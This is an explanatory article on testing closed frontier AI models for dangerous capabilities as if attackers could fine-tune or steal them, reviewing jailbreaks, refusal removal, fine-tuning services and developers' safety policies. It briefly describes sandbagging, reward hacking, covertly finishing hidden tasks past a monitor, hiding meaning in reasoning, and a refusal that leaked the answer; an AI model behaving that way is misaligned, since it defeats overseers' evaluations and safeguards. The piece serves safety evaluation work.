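# Evaluating closed frontier AI models as if attackers could fine-tune them

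## What it means to test a closed model as if attackers could retrain it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Many of these models are closed, meaning that customers use them over the internet while the model itself stays on machines that the developer or its hosting companies control. Testers have to decide what to assume an attacker could do with such a model. The mildest assumption is that the attacker can only send it prompts. A much harsher one is that the attacker can retrain it, first to stop it refusing harmful requests and then to make it better at carrying them out. People disagree about whether the harsher assumption makes sense for a model that its developer has no plans to give out copies of.

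### Weights and fine-tuning

An AI model of this kind is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model produces in response to a given input. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. If the developer posts the file for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. (People often call such models open source, although most come without the data and code that produced them.) *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release because other people already have copies.

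The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than a hundred experts, lists four kinds of closed model: one that no outsider can use, one that people use through an app, one that customers can call from their own software, and one that customers can also fine-tune through the developer's interface.

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on new data or tasks, such as training a general model on a large collection of X-rays for use in hospitals. The first, main round of training is the expensive part, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Fine-tuning starts from the result and can require very little material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which a stronger model had generated. So an attacker who could never afford to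 build a frontier model may still be able to afford to alter one. However, Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and skill, so they expect the risk at the frontier to lie mostly with well-resourced attackers.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Developers protect a closed model with refusal training and with safeguards around the model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Its effect is stored in the weights, so any copy of the weights file includes it. The safeguards around the model are filters (separate programs that read requests and answers and block some of them), monitoring for patterns of abuse, and checks on accounts, with bans for customers who break the rules. These all run on the developer's side and are not part of the weights file.

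OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a recent example of the layering in GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, then added classifiers that monitor the system as a whole, then offline work to detect and disrupt abusers. The model declines more requests from accounts that look riskier. OpenAI also measured how well the refusals stand up to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. On its set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one request in twelve still got through Astra's refusal training.

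Fine-tuning weakens the safeguards trained into a model, and it can do so by accident. Tse and colleagues describe findings that ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's refusals. An attacker who wants to remove the refusals can train against them directly. Fine-tuning doesn't affect a filter that runs on the developer's servers, but anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without that filter.

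### How a refusal can hide an ability

A dangerous-capability evaluation consists of tasks that stand in for steps of a harmful project and a threshold that marks a worrying score. The tasks are often harmless. In biology, one common task is to find errors in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. OpenAI reasons that a novice trying to make a known biological weapon would get stuck on hands-on skills and on working out why an experiment had failed, so a model that is good at troubleshooting could remove an obstacle.

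OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, shows how such a test works. ProtocolQA, a dataset from the research organisation FutureHouse, takes common published protocols, puts a serious error into each, describes the bad result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI made 108 of the multiple-choice questions open-ended, gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and used their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as the threshold. Astra scored 41%. A newer version of the test, in *LABBench2* (2026), uses longer protocols and in some cases requires the model to find the error in the published document itself.

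Scores like these count refusals as wrong answers, so a model that knows the fix but declines to give it gets the same mark as one that has no idea. This made little difference on ProtocolQA, where Astra's score rose only to 45% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. On another test, with 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, Astra scored 63%, but 90% with refusals counted as successes. Its real ability lies somewhere between those two figures, so it could be above or below the test's 80% threshold.

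Outside testers run into the same problem. In April 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the tests, but the refusal training was still in the model. On a series of protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the few remaining runs. In some of the refusals, the model said it could not help, offered a safer alternative, and included part or all of the original answer in that alternative.

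*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, warns that a developer can raise a model's safety score by improving the filter in front of it, without changing what the model can do. A model's willingness to help with dangerous requests is separate from its ability. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, estimated both for several models of the time. They measured ability with multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost never refused, and willingness with 39 questions worded like dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o were about equally able, at 70–75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%.

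The remedy is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Methods include better prompts, tools such as a web browser, repeated attempts, removing refusals and, most intensively, fine-tuning. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a finding by the evaluation nonprofit METR that on certain tasks, differences in elicitation changed results far more than differences between model versions did. On this view, a claim about a model's ability that leaves out the elicitation describes only a test set-up. Even a careful result is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI gives this caveat for its Astra results and lists additional fine-tuning among the things that might bring out more ability.

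### Three kinds of test

Suppose a tester has 100 protocols for routine laboratory tasks, such as growing yeast or copying a stretch of DNA. Each contains one deliberate error, and the tester has set a threshold of 80 errors found. The scores below are invented to show how the same model can produce three different results.

An as-deployed test leaves all the model's safeguards on. The model finds 50 of the errors and misses 25. A refusal or a filter blocks the remaining 25 because the wording looks too much like riskier biology, so the score is 50. That is a fair measure of what an ordinary customer would get, but a poor one of what the model could do. Bowen and colleagues call this a post-mitigation evaluation, and add that it can only set a lower bound on the harm an attacker might do, since people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

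In a safeguards-off test, the tester disables the filters and, ideally, also swaps in a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions without refusing harmful ones. Now the model attempts all 100 protocols and finds 68 errors. It had the ability to find the extra 18 all along. A helpful-only model doesn't always exist, though. Bowen and colleagues explain that a developer may train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same stage, which leaves no earlier version without refusals, so someone has to make one for the test. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 removed only some of the safeguards, with the filters off and the refusals still on.

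Removing a model's refusals reveals existing abilities without adding new ones. OpenAI's results support this, at least on tasks where refusals weren't the obstacle. OpenAI had Astra and a helpful-only version of it predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. The ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35 (higher is better). On a second prediction task, the ordinary model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45.

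In a fine-tuned test, the tester also trains the model for the task. For example, the tester might train it on several thousand other faulty protocols with the errors marked, then give it the original 100, in which it might find 85 errors. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes a real test of this kind. OpenAI's researchers trained refusals out of a model and separately trained it, with relevant data and tools, to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks.

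In the invented example, only the fine-tuned score passes the bar. The most cautious reading of the as-deployed result counts all 25 refusals as successes, which gives 75 and still falls short. That adjusted score is a ceiling for the model as deployed, but not for a model that someone has trained further. Whether fine-tuning would add 17 points to a real frontier model, or two, or none, is an empirical question, and the answer will vary with the task and the attacker's budget.

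### What each kind of access gives an attacker

Each test corresponds to an attacker with a certain kind of access. The table lists four kinds of access and what happens to the safeguards under each.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Refusal training | Filters | Monitoring and account bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Send requests and read the answers | Works | Work | Work |
| Use with a successful jailbreak | Get answers the model would normally refuse, at its existing level of ability | Fails for those requests | Work, unless the jailbreak also gets past them | Work; the developer can also block the jailbreak once it finds it |
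| A fine-tuning service | Train the model on chosen data, then use the result on the developer's servers | Training can weaken or remove it | Work on both training data and answers, unless the attacker disguises them | Work |
| Possession of the weights | Run the model privately and retrain it at will | Training can remove it | Gone | Gone |

The as-deployed test fits the first row of the table. The safeguards-off test fits the worst case of the second row, in which the jailbreak works every time and doesn't reduce the model's quality. Neither test covers the bottom half of the table, where attackers can improve the model. The rows in that half differ in whether the developer is still involved. The developer can monitor a fine-tuning customer and close the account, but can't take back weights that someone already holds or apply later fixes to that copy.

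The last row describes the access attackers have to an open-weight model from the day it is released, so the case for testing a fine-tuned version is easy to make. The case is less obvious for a model whose weights will never be published, because the bottom two rows seem irrelevant. Some developers' policies appear to treat them that way. One safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives "doing fine tuning if the weights will be released" as its example of matching the test to the attacker's access.

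There are three possible reasons to test a closed model this way. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives paying customers the access described in the third row. Someone might steal the weights, which would give the thief the access described in the fourth row. The developer might also publish the weights later, which would give everyone that same access.

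## Which attacker the test should assume, and who says so

Before choosing among these tests, a developer has to decide what it wants to claim. It might claim that its customers can't use the model to make a weapon, which is a claim about the service. Or it might make the stronger claim that nobody could, even with a copy of the weights. A test can support the first claim without supporting the second.

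If the developer only wants to make the claim about the service, testers should attack the service as it stands, with every filter on. When customers can only send prompts, there's little point in fine-tuning the model for the test, because that would measure an ability no customer can reach. If the developer also sells fine-tuning, testers should fine-tune too, through the same paid interface and under the same checks as any other customer.

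The claim about the file needs a harsher test. Someone who steals a model to get help with a particular weapon has no reason to stop at removing the refusals. If training on relevant data would make the model more useful, the thief will train it. The same holds for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, and that test has to come before the release. Developers can fix bugs in ordinary open-source software after release because most users want the corrected version, but people who want a model for its dangerous abilities will keep the old one.

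Besides fine-tuning the model, an attacker who has the weights can adjust its internal signals while it runs, use those signals to search for jailbreaks automatically, or merge it with another model. A test of the weights should allow all of these attacks. The developer may harden the model against fine-tuning before the test, but it shouldn't forbid testers to undo the hardening, because a thief would ignore the ban.

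People disagree about whether the developer of a closed model has to make the claim about the file at all. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on a report of August 2026, describes a model that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps for its own staff and considers somewhat more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders can't send this model prompts, so to misuse it they would have to steal it or get help from an insider. A claim about how much harm a thief could do with it is therefore a claim about the file.

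### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic has stated its assumptions about attackers since September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Its treatment of attackers who fine-tune models has changed a good deal since then.

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. For example, a malicious actor might steal a model that could help produce weapons of mass destruction. A model would reach the third risk level, ASL-3, if it could substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, either immediately or after further work, such as fine-tuning, that cost less than 1% as much as its training. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and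 keep running without human help. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker could almost certainly train away a model's refusals within the 1% limit, so refusals were probably irrelevant to its level. It therefore defined the level by underlying knowledge and abilities "to account for the possibility of model theft and subsequent fine-tuning".

When Anthropic wanted to release an ASL-3 model, it would test the model's refusals and filters. Experts would spend many dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from the model with these safeguards on. If customers could fine-tune the model, the experts had to attack it that way too, and Anthropic warned that a model might be unable to pass if customers could fine-tune it without moderation. If Anthropic discovered that testers had underestimated a model already on sale, and that it could reach the next level, it would stop offering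 the model to new customers and look for serious risks among the existing ones.

By May 2025, Anthropic had dropped the 1% figure. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) instead required the company to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model. Under the policy, testers should assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible, and so should test the model without its refusal training. It required only basic fine-tuning, to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Testers only had to consider what a realistic attacker might gain from further fine-tuning, or from expert prompting and scaffolding (software around the model that helps it plan and use tools). A team could therefore meet the minimum with a safeguards-off test, without training the model on a dangerous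 task.

Anthropic covered the remaining risk with headroom, a gap between what the model could do when tested and the level that would count as dangerous. The gap allowed for gains in capability in the months after the test if someone altered the model through one of Anthropic's fine-tuning products or stole it. Anthropic said these gains are very difficult to estimate. They would be easier to estimate if testers fine-tuned some models for dangerous tasks and recorded how much the scores rose, but Anthropic didn't require that.

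Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, still covers attackers who steal and retrain a model, but drops the instructions on how to test for them. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that the developer give a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. For models that could help invent new weapons, the argument has to cover well-resourced teams, and Anthropic mentions modified weights as well as stolen ones. The policy doesn't require testers to test without refusals, do a minimum amount of fine-tuning or match an attacker's resources.

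Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't promise to follow them alone, although it expects to meet the one about known weapons. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with its threat models, test results and reasoning. It says it can't yet give much detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that it dropped rules like the 1% figure in 2024 because specific methods can go out of date. Those are fair reasons for leaving out a number, but weaker ones for leaving out the instruction to test without refusals, which fits in one sentence and which Anthropic kept following.

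### OpenAI and the access it expects

OpenAI matches the test to the access it expects people to have. The example quoted earlier, in which testers fine-tune a model if the developer is going to release its weights, comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Consistent with that example, OpenAI ran its worst-case fine-tuned test on a model it was about to release with open weights, while its tests of the closed GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, went no further than a helpful-only version.

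Expected access means the access a developer plans to give, so it excludes theft of the weights. OpenAI's example doesn't rule out fine-tuning a closed model for a test, but it gives testers no reason to do so, even if thieves would want the weights.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 with Californian and European law in mind, also bases its risk assessment on deployment. The assessment covers models deployed to outsiders and, in some cases, models used inside the company, for the risks that arise when something gets around oversight mechanisms. On that wording, the theft of a model that OpenAI never released seems to fall outside the assessment, whereas Anthropic's 2023 category of containment risk covered such a theft.

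### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview are a detailed example of current practice with a closed model. For the chemical and biological tests, Anthropic ran both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version, and generally reported the higher score. It let the model reason at length in most of the tests and gave it search tools or specialised software. Its account of these tests doesn't mention training the model on the tasks themselves, so they were safeguards-off tests with good tools.

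In one of them, biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used the helpful-only Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview fell well short of the mark Anthropic had set for a notable result, which was fewer than 1.8 failures. The trial can't show how many of the 4.3 failures would have disappeared if Anthropic had first trained the model on virology protocols.

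Other scores were much closer to the threshold. On a long virology task where Anthropic treated anything above 0.80 as notable, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79. A little more elicitation could have raised Opus 4.6 above 0.80. That would have made no difference here, because Anthropic was already protecting Opus 4.6 as a model that might help people make known weapons.

Mythos Preview did worse than both Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past the checks DNA-synthesis companies run on orders, although it was the stronger model on most other biology tests. Either it is worse at this task, or the test didn't show its full ability. Training a copy on similar tasks would be one way to find out.

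In February, Anthropic had relied on the same kind of test for a stronger claim. The *Risk Report* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much, and those using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.7 times as much. Both results were below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, but it gave Opus 4 the stronger protections anyway because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

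Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 and other less capable models under lighter protections because it judged that they could do little to help an attacker "even if fully accessible to them". An attacker with full access to the weights could retrain the model, so the claim also covers retrained versions. The trial supporting the claim used the model without its safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't describe training the model for the task. The gap between 1.7 and 2.8 leaves room for some gain from fine-tuning, though only testing a fine-tuned model would show how large that gain is.

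Anthropic also lets some vetted customers work without the real-time filters. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 such users, and Anthropic does the same for US government users with security clearances on classified networks. A rogue employee at one of these organisations would face no filters, but still couldn't access the weights. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, with the filters off and the refusals on, comes close to the access that employee would have.

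Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 shows how a deployed service can perform differently from the model weights behind it. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect cyber requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. A test of Fable 5 as customers use it therefore measures the classifiers and the older model. It doesn't measure what Fable 5's own weights can do, and a thief would have those weights without the classifiers.

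Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new biological weapons, but it was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Testing a fine-tuned version could matter most when the judgement about a threshold is this close. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again used a helpful-only version in at least one evaluation, on influence campaigns.

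Anthropic's own documents only partly support the criticism that it doesn't fine-tune models for its evaluations at all. In a risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged doing no fine-tuning-based elicitation "for most of these evaluations", but it was referring to tests of whether the model can act covertly, for example by finishing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and not to the weapons tests. The criticism also matches the methods that Anthropic describes for its biology tests. However, Anthropic did use fine-tuning in a separate evaluation of whether the model hides meaning in its written reasoning.

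### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report a model's test results both with and without its safeguards, because either result alone is misleading. A low score with safeguards on could mean that the model can't do the task, in which case a thief gains little by stealing it. It could also mean that the safeguards stopped the model, in which case safety depends on how well they resist jailbreaks and how well the developer guards the weights.

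A score measured without safeguards can overstate the danger, because it makes a well-protected service look as dangerous as an unprotected one. For instance, a regulator who saw only the ability scores for o1 and GPT-4o would treat the two models alike, although GPT-4o complied far more often with dangerous requests. If the regulator saw only the refusal rates, they might think that o1 knew less.

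Bowen and colleagues want companies to disclose to approved government bodies their test results from before and after safeguards are added, using standard methods, so that officials have the evidence to set rules on deployment, access and safety. The "before" test only covers a model without safeguards, so a developer making a claim about theft would also need to test a model trained for the task.

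### The case against assuming that the attacker will fine-tune

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that serious evaluations may be very time-consuming because they will probably need fine-tuning. Its policy that year called for tests at least every three months. Anthropic later found that this schedule led teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months.

Money is also a constraint. In its February report, Anthropic reserved its more expensive trials with human participants for models whose level of protection was still in doubt. It would be sensible to ration fine-tuned tests the same way, because if a model already has the developer's strongest protections, a higher score changes little unless there is a higher threshold to cross. The cost of testing is a good reason to fine-tune fewer models, but it doesn't affect whether a thief would fine-tune a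 stolen one.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a tester trains a model on a huge collection of virology papers, the model will probably do better on a virology quiz, even if it saw the same papers in its original training. The quiz may then measure the effect of the training set instead of how dangerous the model is. Anthropic had a similar concern about its covertness tests. It thought naive methods, such as training the model directly against a monitor, would produce unrealistically good results.

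How serious this is depends on what training data the attacker could get. A thief who could assemble the same virology papers could get the same improvement, but if the training set consists of questions by the people who wrote the test, the improvement may not be available to anyone else. This is a reason to choose the training data carefully. The technique itself is ordinary, since machine-learning researchers often fine-tune a general model on similar problems to find out how well it can do on a task.

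Training a model on test-like tasks would spoil the test if the developer then released that model, because it would have learned what the test contains. Testers can avoid this by training a separate copy. Attackers aside, training a copy also helps with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, because it is a way to make the model show what it can do. Anthropic accepted that without such training it couldn't rule out every form of sandbagging in its covertness tests.

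Some people think theft is the wrong thing to worry about. In May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its security had to stop, it explained that the danger it had in mind for known weapons involved large numbers of people with unguarded access to a model. A universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request in an area, is more likely than theft to cause that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about OpenAI's 2025 text, makes the related argument that biological and cyber misuse of a model people reach over the internet is relatively low-stakes, because the developer can withdraw the model and small-scale misuse would probably come to light before anything large.

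Both arguments work well for customers who misuse a service but don't help much with a capable thief. A developer can't withdraw a stolen file. Developers also can't count on a small biological incident coming first as a warning, and Anthropic gives the potential lack of early warning signs as one reason to treat such attacks as a high priority. For new kinds of weapon, the attacker in Anthropic's 2026 policy is a well-resourced team, so a single theft could be enough.

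The remaining argument is that developers should keep the weights safe and not worry about what a thief would do with them. This position is mostly implicit in what developers do. If a developer tests a closed model with its safeguards off but doesn't fine-tune it, and then describes how well it guards the weights, it is in effect relying on security to stop attackers from fine-tuning the model. Anthropic comes close to this in its February report, where it judges that most attackers would find the weights of its better-protected models difficult to steal.

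Security is the right remedy for theft, but the developer uses the test to decide how much security a model needs. For example, the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required stronger security for a model that reached the threshold for helping people make weapons, but not for one safely below it. If the test underestimates what a thief could do with a model, the developer will keep that model under the weaker security, which makes it easier to steal.

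## The first ground: fine-tuning services sold to customers

An attacker can retrain a model without stealing it if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Customers send in their own data, pay for the training and use the altered model without receiving its weights. OpenAI has sold such a service directly. Cloud companies, which host AI models and rent out access to them, also sell fine-tuning. Microsoft offers it for OpenAI's models, Google Cloud for Google's Gemini models, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for Amazon's models and a few from other companies.

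If customers could fine-tune a developer's strongest model through a service like this, that would be a very good reason to fine-tune the model in safety tests. In late 2026 these services mostly cover older and smaller models, so they are a weaker reason to fine-tune the strongest ones.

### From upload to use

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets out the usual steps. The customer writes a file of sample requests, each with the answer the model should give, and uploads it. The file needs at least 10 examples. OpenAI suggests starting with 50 and says it sees improvements with 50 to 100. OpenAI's machines then adjust the weights, which can take minutes or hours. A sample job in the guide, on the smallest GPT-4.1 model, took about 15 minutes. The customer then gets a name for the new model and can send it requests like any other model, or train it further.

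The provider keeps the fine-tuned model. Microsoft tells customers who fine-tune models on its pay-as-you-go service that they can't download the result, although nobody else can use it.

The provider can step in before training, after it, and while the customer is using the model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes automatic checks before and after training. Microsoft first scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds any above a set severity. After training, it simulates a conversation with the new model and looks for the same kinds of content in the answers. If it finds too much, the customer can't deploy the model. Customers can't change these limits, and they don't pay for a job that fails. Microsoft says one reason for the checks is to stop bad actors from adapting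 powerful models.

OpenAI also tests the new model on a longer list of categories before the customer can use it. One category covers advice on committing illicit acts, such as shoplifting. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories caused the block.

All of these checks look for harmful content and don't measure whether the training has made the model better at anything. A model that had become much more useful for fixing failed experiments might pass them all, because good laboratory advice isn't violent or hateful. A safety tester can therefore infer something about how a model behaves from its passing the provider's checks, but very little about what it can do. In 2023, Anthropic said that if it offered automated fine-tuning for models at its ordinary risk level, it would filter the data for harmfulness and also check that the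 training hadn't weakened the model's existing safeguards. That second check would detect whether a model had stopped refusing harmful requests, but it wouldn't detect new skills either.

After that, the provider has to rely on monitoring how people use the model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models with content filters and abuse detection. For more dangerous models, Anthropic's 2023 policy also called for keeping requests and answers for at least 30 days, to help in an emergency. Microsoft's fine-tuning checks keep only the verdict on whether the customer may use the model. That protects customers' data but leaves investigators little to examine later.

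### Training on answers and training by reward

How much a customer can change a model depends partly on the kind of training. The process described above, which the companies call supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example answers. Some providers also sell reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies questions and a way of scoring the model's answers, and the training rewards answers that score well.

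Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* illustrates this with a puzzle. The model gets the digits 1 to 9 in order and has to put arithmetic signs between them so that the total is 100. A customer training the model on example answers would have to solve many puzzles like this and write out the solutions. To train it by reward, the customer could instead write a short program, called a grader, that checks the total and awards a point if it is 100. The model then tries many answers, the grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely, as Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes.

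Fine-tuning on example answers works best when it's easy to show what a good answer looks like. Google Cloud recommends it for tasks such as classifying text or summarising simple material. It can also change how readily a model refuses, since a refusal is one kind of answer. It can teach a skill or bring out one that the model has but seldom uses, but someone has to write the good answers first. An attacker who needs the model's help because they lack expertise would find it hard to write them, unless they can copy the answers from an expert or a stronger model.

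Training by reward could teach a model things the customer doesn't know. Google recommends it for problems that need a lot of reasoning and for cases where nobody has correct answers to copy. The attacker still needs a reliable way to score attempts, which is much easier in some fields than in others. A program can check in seconds whether code runs, but finding out whether a biology protocol works usually takes an expert or a laboratory. If the grader is poor, the model may only learn to get high scores without getting better at the task. Microsoft warns customers about this problem, known as reward hacking.

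A safety test therefore has to use every kind of training the provider sells. If customers can train a model with rewards and the testers train it only on example answers, the testers could miss most of the gain on hard reasoning tasks.

Most attackers could afford these prices. Microsoft pauses a reward-training job when the bill reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further limit on cost. The pause protects customers from an unexpectedly large bill, and testers shouldn't treat $5,000 as the most an attacker will spend.

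### Which models customers can fine-tune

Anthropic has a small presence in this market. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced that all AWS customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, and that Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models, was the only fully managed service where customers could fine-tune a Claude model. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists the models that customers can currently fine-tune there. The table shows that list alongside other companies' offerings, with the month of the information, because these lists change often.

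| Seller | Models | Who can train them | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Existing customers who still use a fine-tuned model, until January 6, 2027 | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's o4-mini, by reward | Customers generally | June 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT-5, by reward | Invited customers only | June 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by reward | Customers, through a test version of the interface | August 2026 |
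| AWS | Claude 3 Haiku (the only Claude model) | Customers, in one US region | July 2026 |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026 it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On July 2 it extended the ban to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and after January 6, 2027 nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Models that customers have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 on January 14, so a version trained on the last possible day will work for about a week. OpenAI also scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, according to its *Deprecations* page.

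Microsoft sells more extensive fine-tuning of OpenAI's models than OpenAI does. By May 2026, it had moved reward training on GPT-5 out of preview for invited customers. This is probably the most important entry in the table, because it combines the strongest OpenAI model available for fine-tuning with the kind of training that can add the most capability. But the model is the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which OpenAI plans to retire from its own service on December 11, 2026.

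Google has changed which models customers can fine-tune more than once. In 2025, Google Cloud let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top model of its generation. The next generation, Gemini 3, launched without that option. In a 2026 post on a Google forum, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer who relied on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro complained that Google was about to shut it down and that they couldn't fine-tune any Gemini 3 model to replace it. In *Allowlist request*, another customer asked Google for special permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. By August, customers could use reward training on both that model and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Flash models are Google's smaller, faster models.

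The only Claude model that AWS customers can fine-tune dates from March 2024 and was Anthropic's most compact model when the fine-tuning service opened. AWS now hosts far newer Claude models for ordinary use, including Claude Opus 5.5, which appears in AWS's *Anthropic* catalogue. AWS's July list of models that customers can fine-tune also included Amazon's own Nova models and several of Meta's Llama models. The Llama models have open weights, so an attacker can already download and retrain them without any screening.

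The same point weakens the case for worrying about GPT-4.1 or Claude 3 Haiku. An attacker who wants a model to retrain can download a newer and better one. The paid service does save them from finding the computing power and skill to run a large model themselves, which could matter to someone working alone. But based on what the companies offered in the second half of 2026, a fine-tuning service is rarely a reason to test fine-tuned versions of the strongest closed models. Microsoft's fine-tuning service for GPT-5 comes closest to being one.

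### Testing the service that customers get

Where a service does exist, the rule in Anthropic's 2023 policy fits it well. Experts had to attack a high-risk model in every way that customers would be able to use it, including fine-tuning, and the model passed only if they found "no practically important catastrophic misuse". This stops a developer from testing a model only with prompts, getting a reassuring result, and then selling a product that the result doesn't cover.

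Anthropic's warning that a model might never pass was about *unmoderated* fine-tuning and the release of weights. A service that screens the training data, checks the fine-tuned model and monitors its use might pass where an unmoderated one would fail. Testers can find out only by leaving those safeguards on.

If testers switch off the provider's screening and train the model however they like, they will overstate the risk from customers. In the earlier invented example, a model had to find errors in 100 laboratory protocols, 80 was the danger mark, and a tester who trained the model freely got a score of 85. Suppose another tester buys fine-tuning like any other customer. The provider rejects part of the training file, so the model learns less, and a filter blocks some of its answers. The model scores 71. On that evidence, the service keeps customers below the danger mark, and a developer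 who looked only at the 85 would withdraw a product that was safe to sell. If the second tester scored 84 instead, the screening would have achieved almost nothing, and the developer would have to improve it or close the service.

Developers can't assume that they are in the better of those situations, because researchers have got harmful training past providers' screening. Testers have to make a serious attempt to do the same, using an ordinary account that the provider's monitoring treats like any other. If the provider notices them and closes the account, they should record how much help they had already got. They should also keep trying after a rejection, because they won't learn much from one failed attempt. A real attacker loses little by trying again, since Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its checks.

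A pass applies only to the service as it was when tested. If the provider adds reinforcement learning, loosens a filter or raises the limit on training data, the testers need to re-evaluate it. A pass is also not evidence about what a thief could do with the model's weights.

### If the developer withholds the service

A developer could avoid all this by not selling fine-tuning. If nobody outside the company can train a model, customers can't misuse fine-tuning and there's no service to test. Anthropic's stronger models seem to be closed to outside fine-tuning now, and OpenAI's own platform is moving toward the same policy. But this only works if the service is closed to everyone and stays closed.

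Invited customers are the exception. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could give vetted researchers access to dangerous abilities when a beneficial use, such as cancer research, depended on them. The policy required strong oversight and strict security at the organisations involved. Vetting people makes it less likely that one of them is an attacker, but it doesn't limit what a rogue employee or someone who had broken into the account could do with the model. The ordinary test covers invited customers who get the same screening as everyone else. But lighter screening is often the point of an invitation, and in that case the testers need to work under the same lighter rules.

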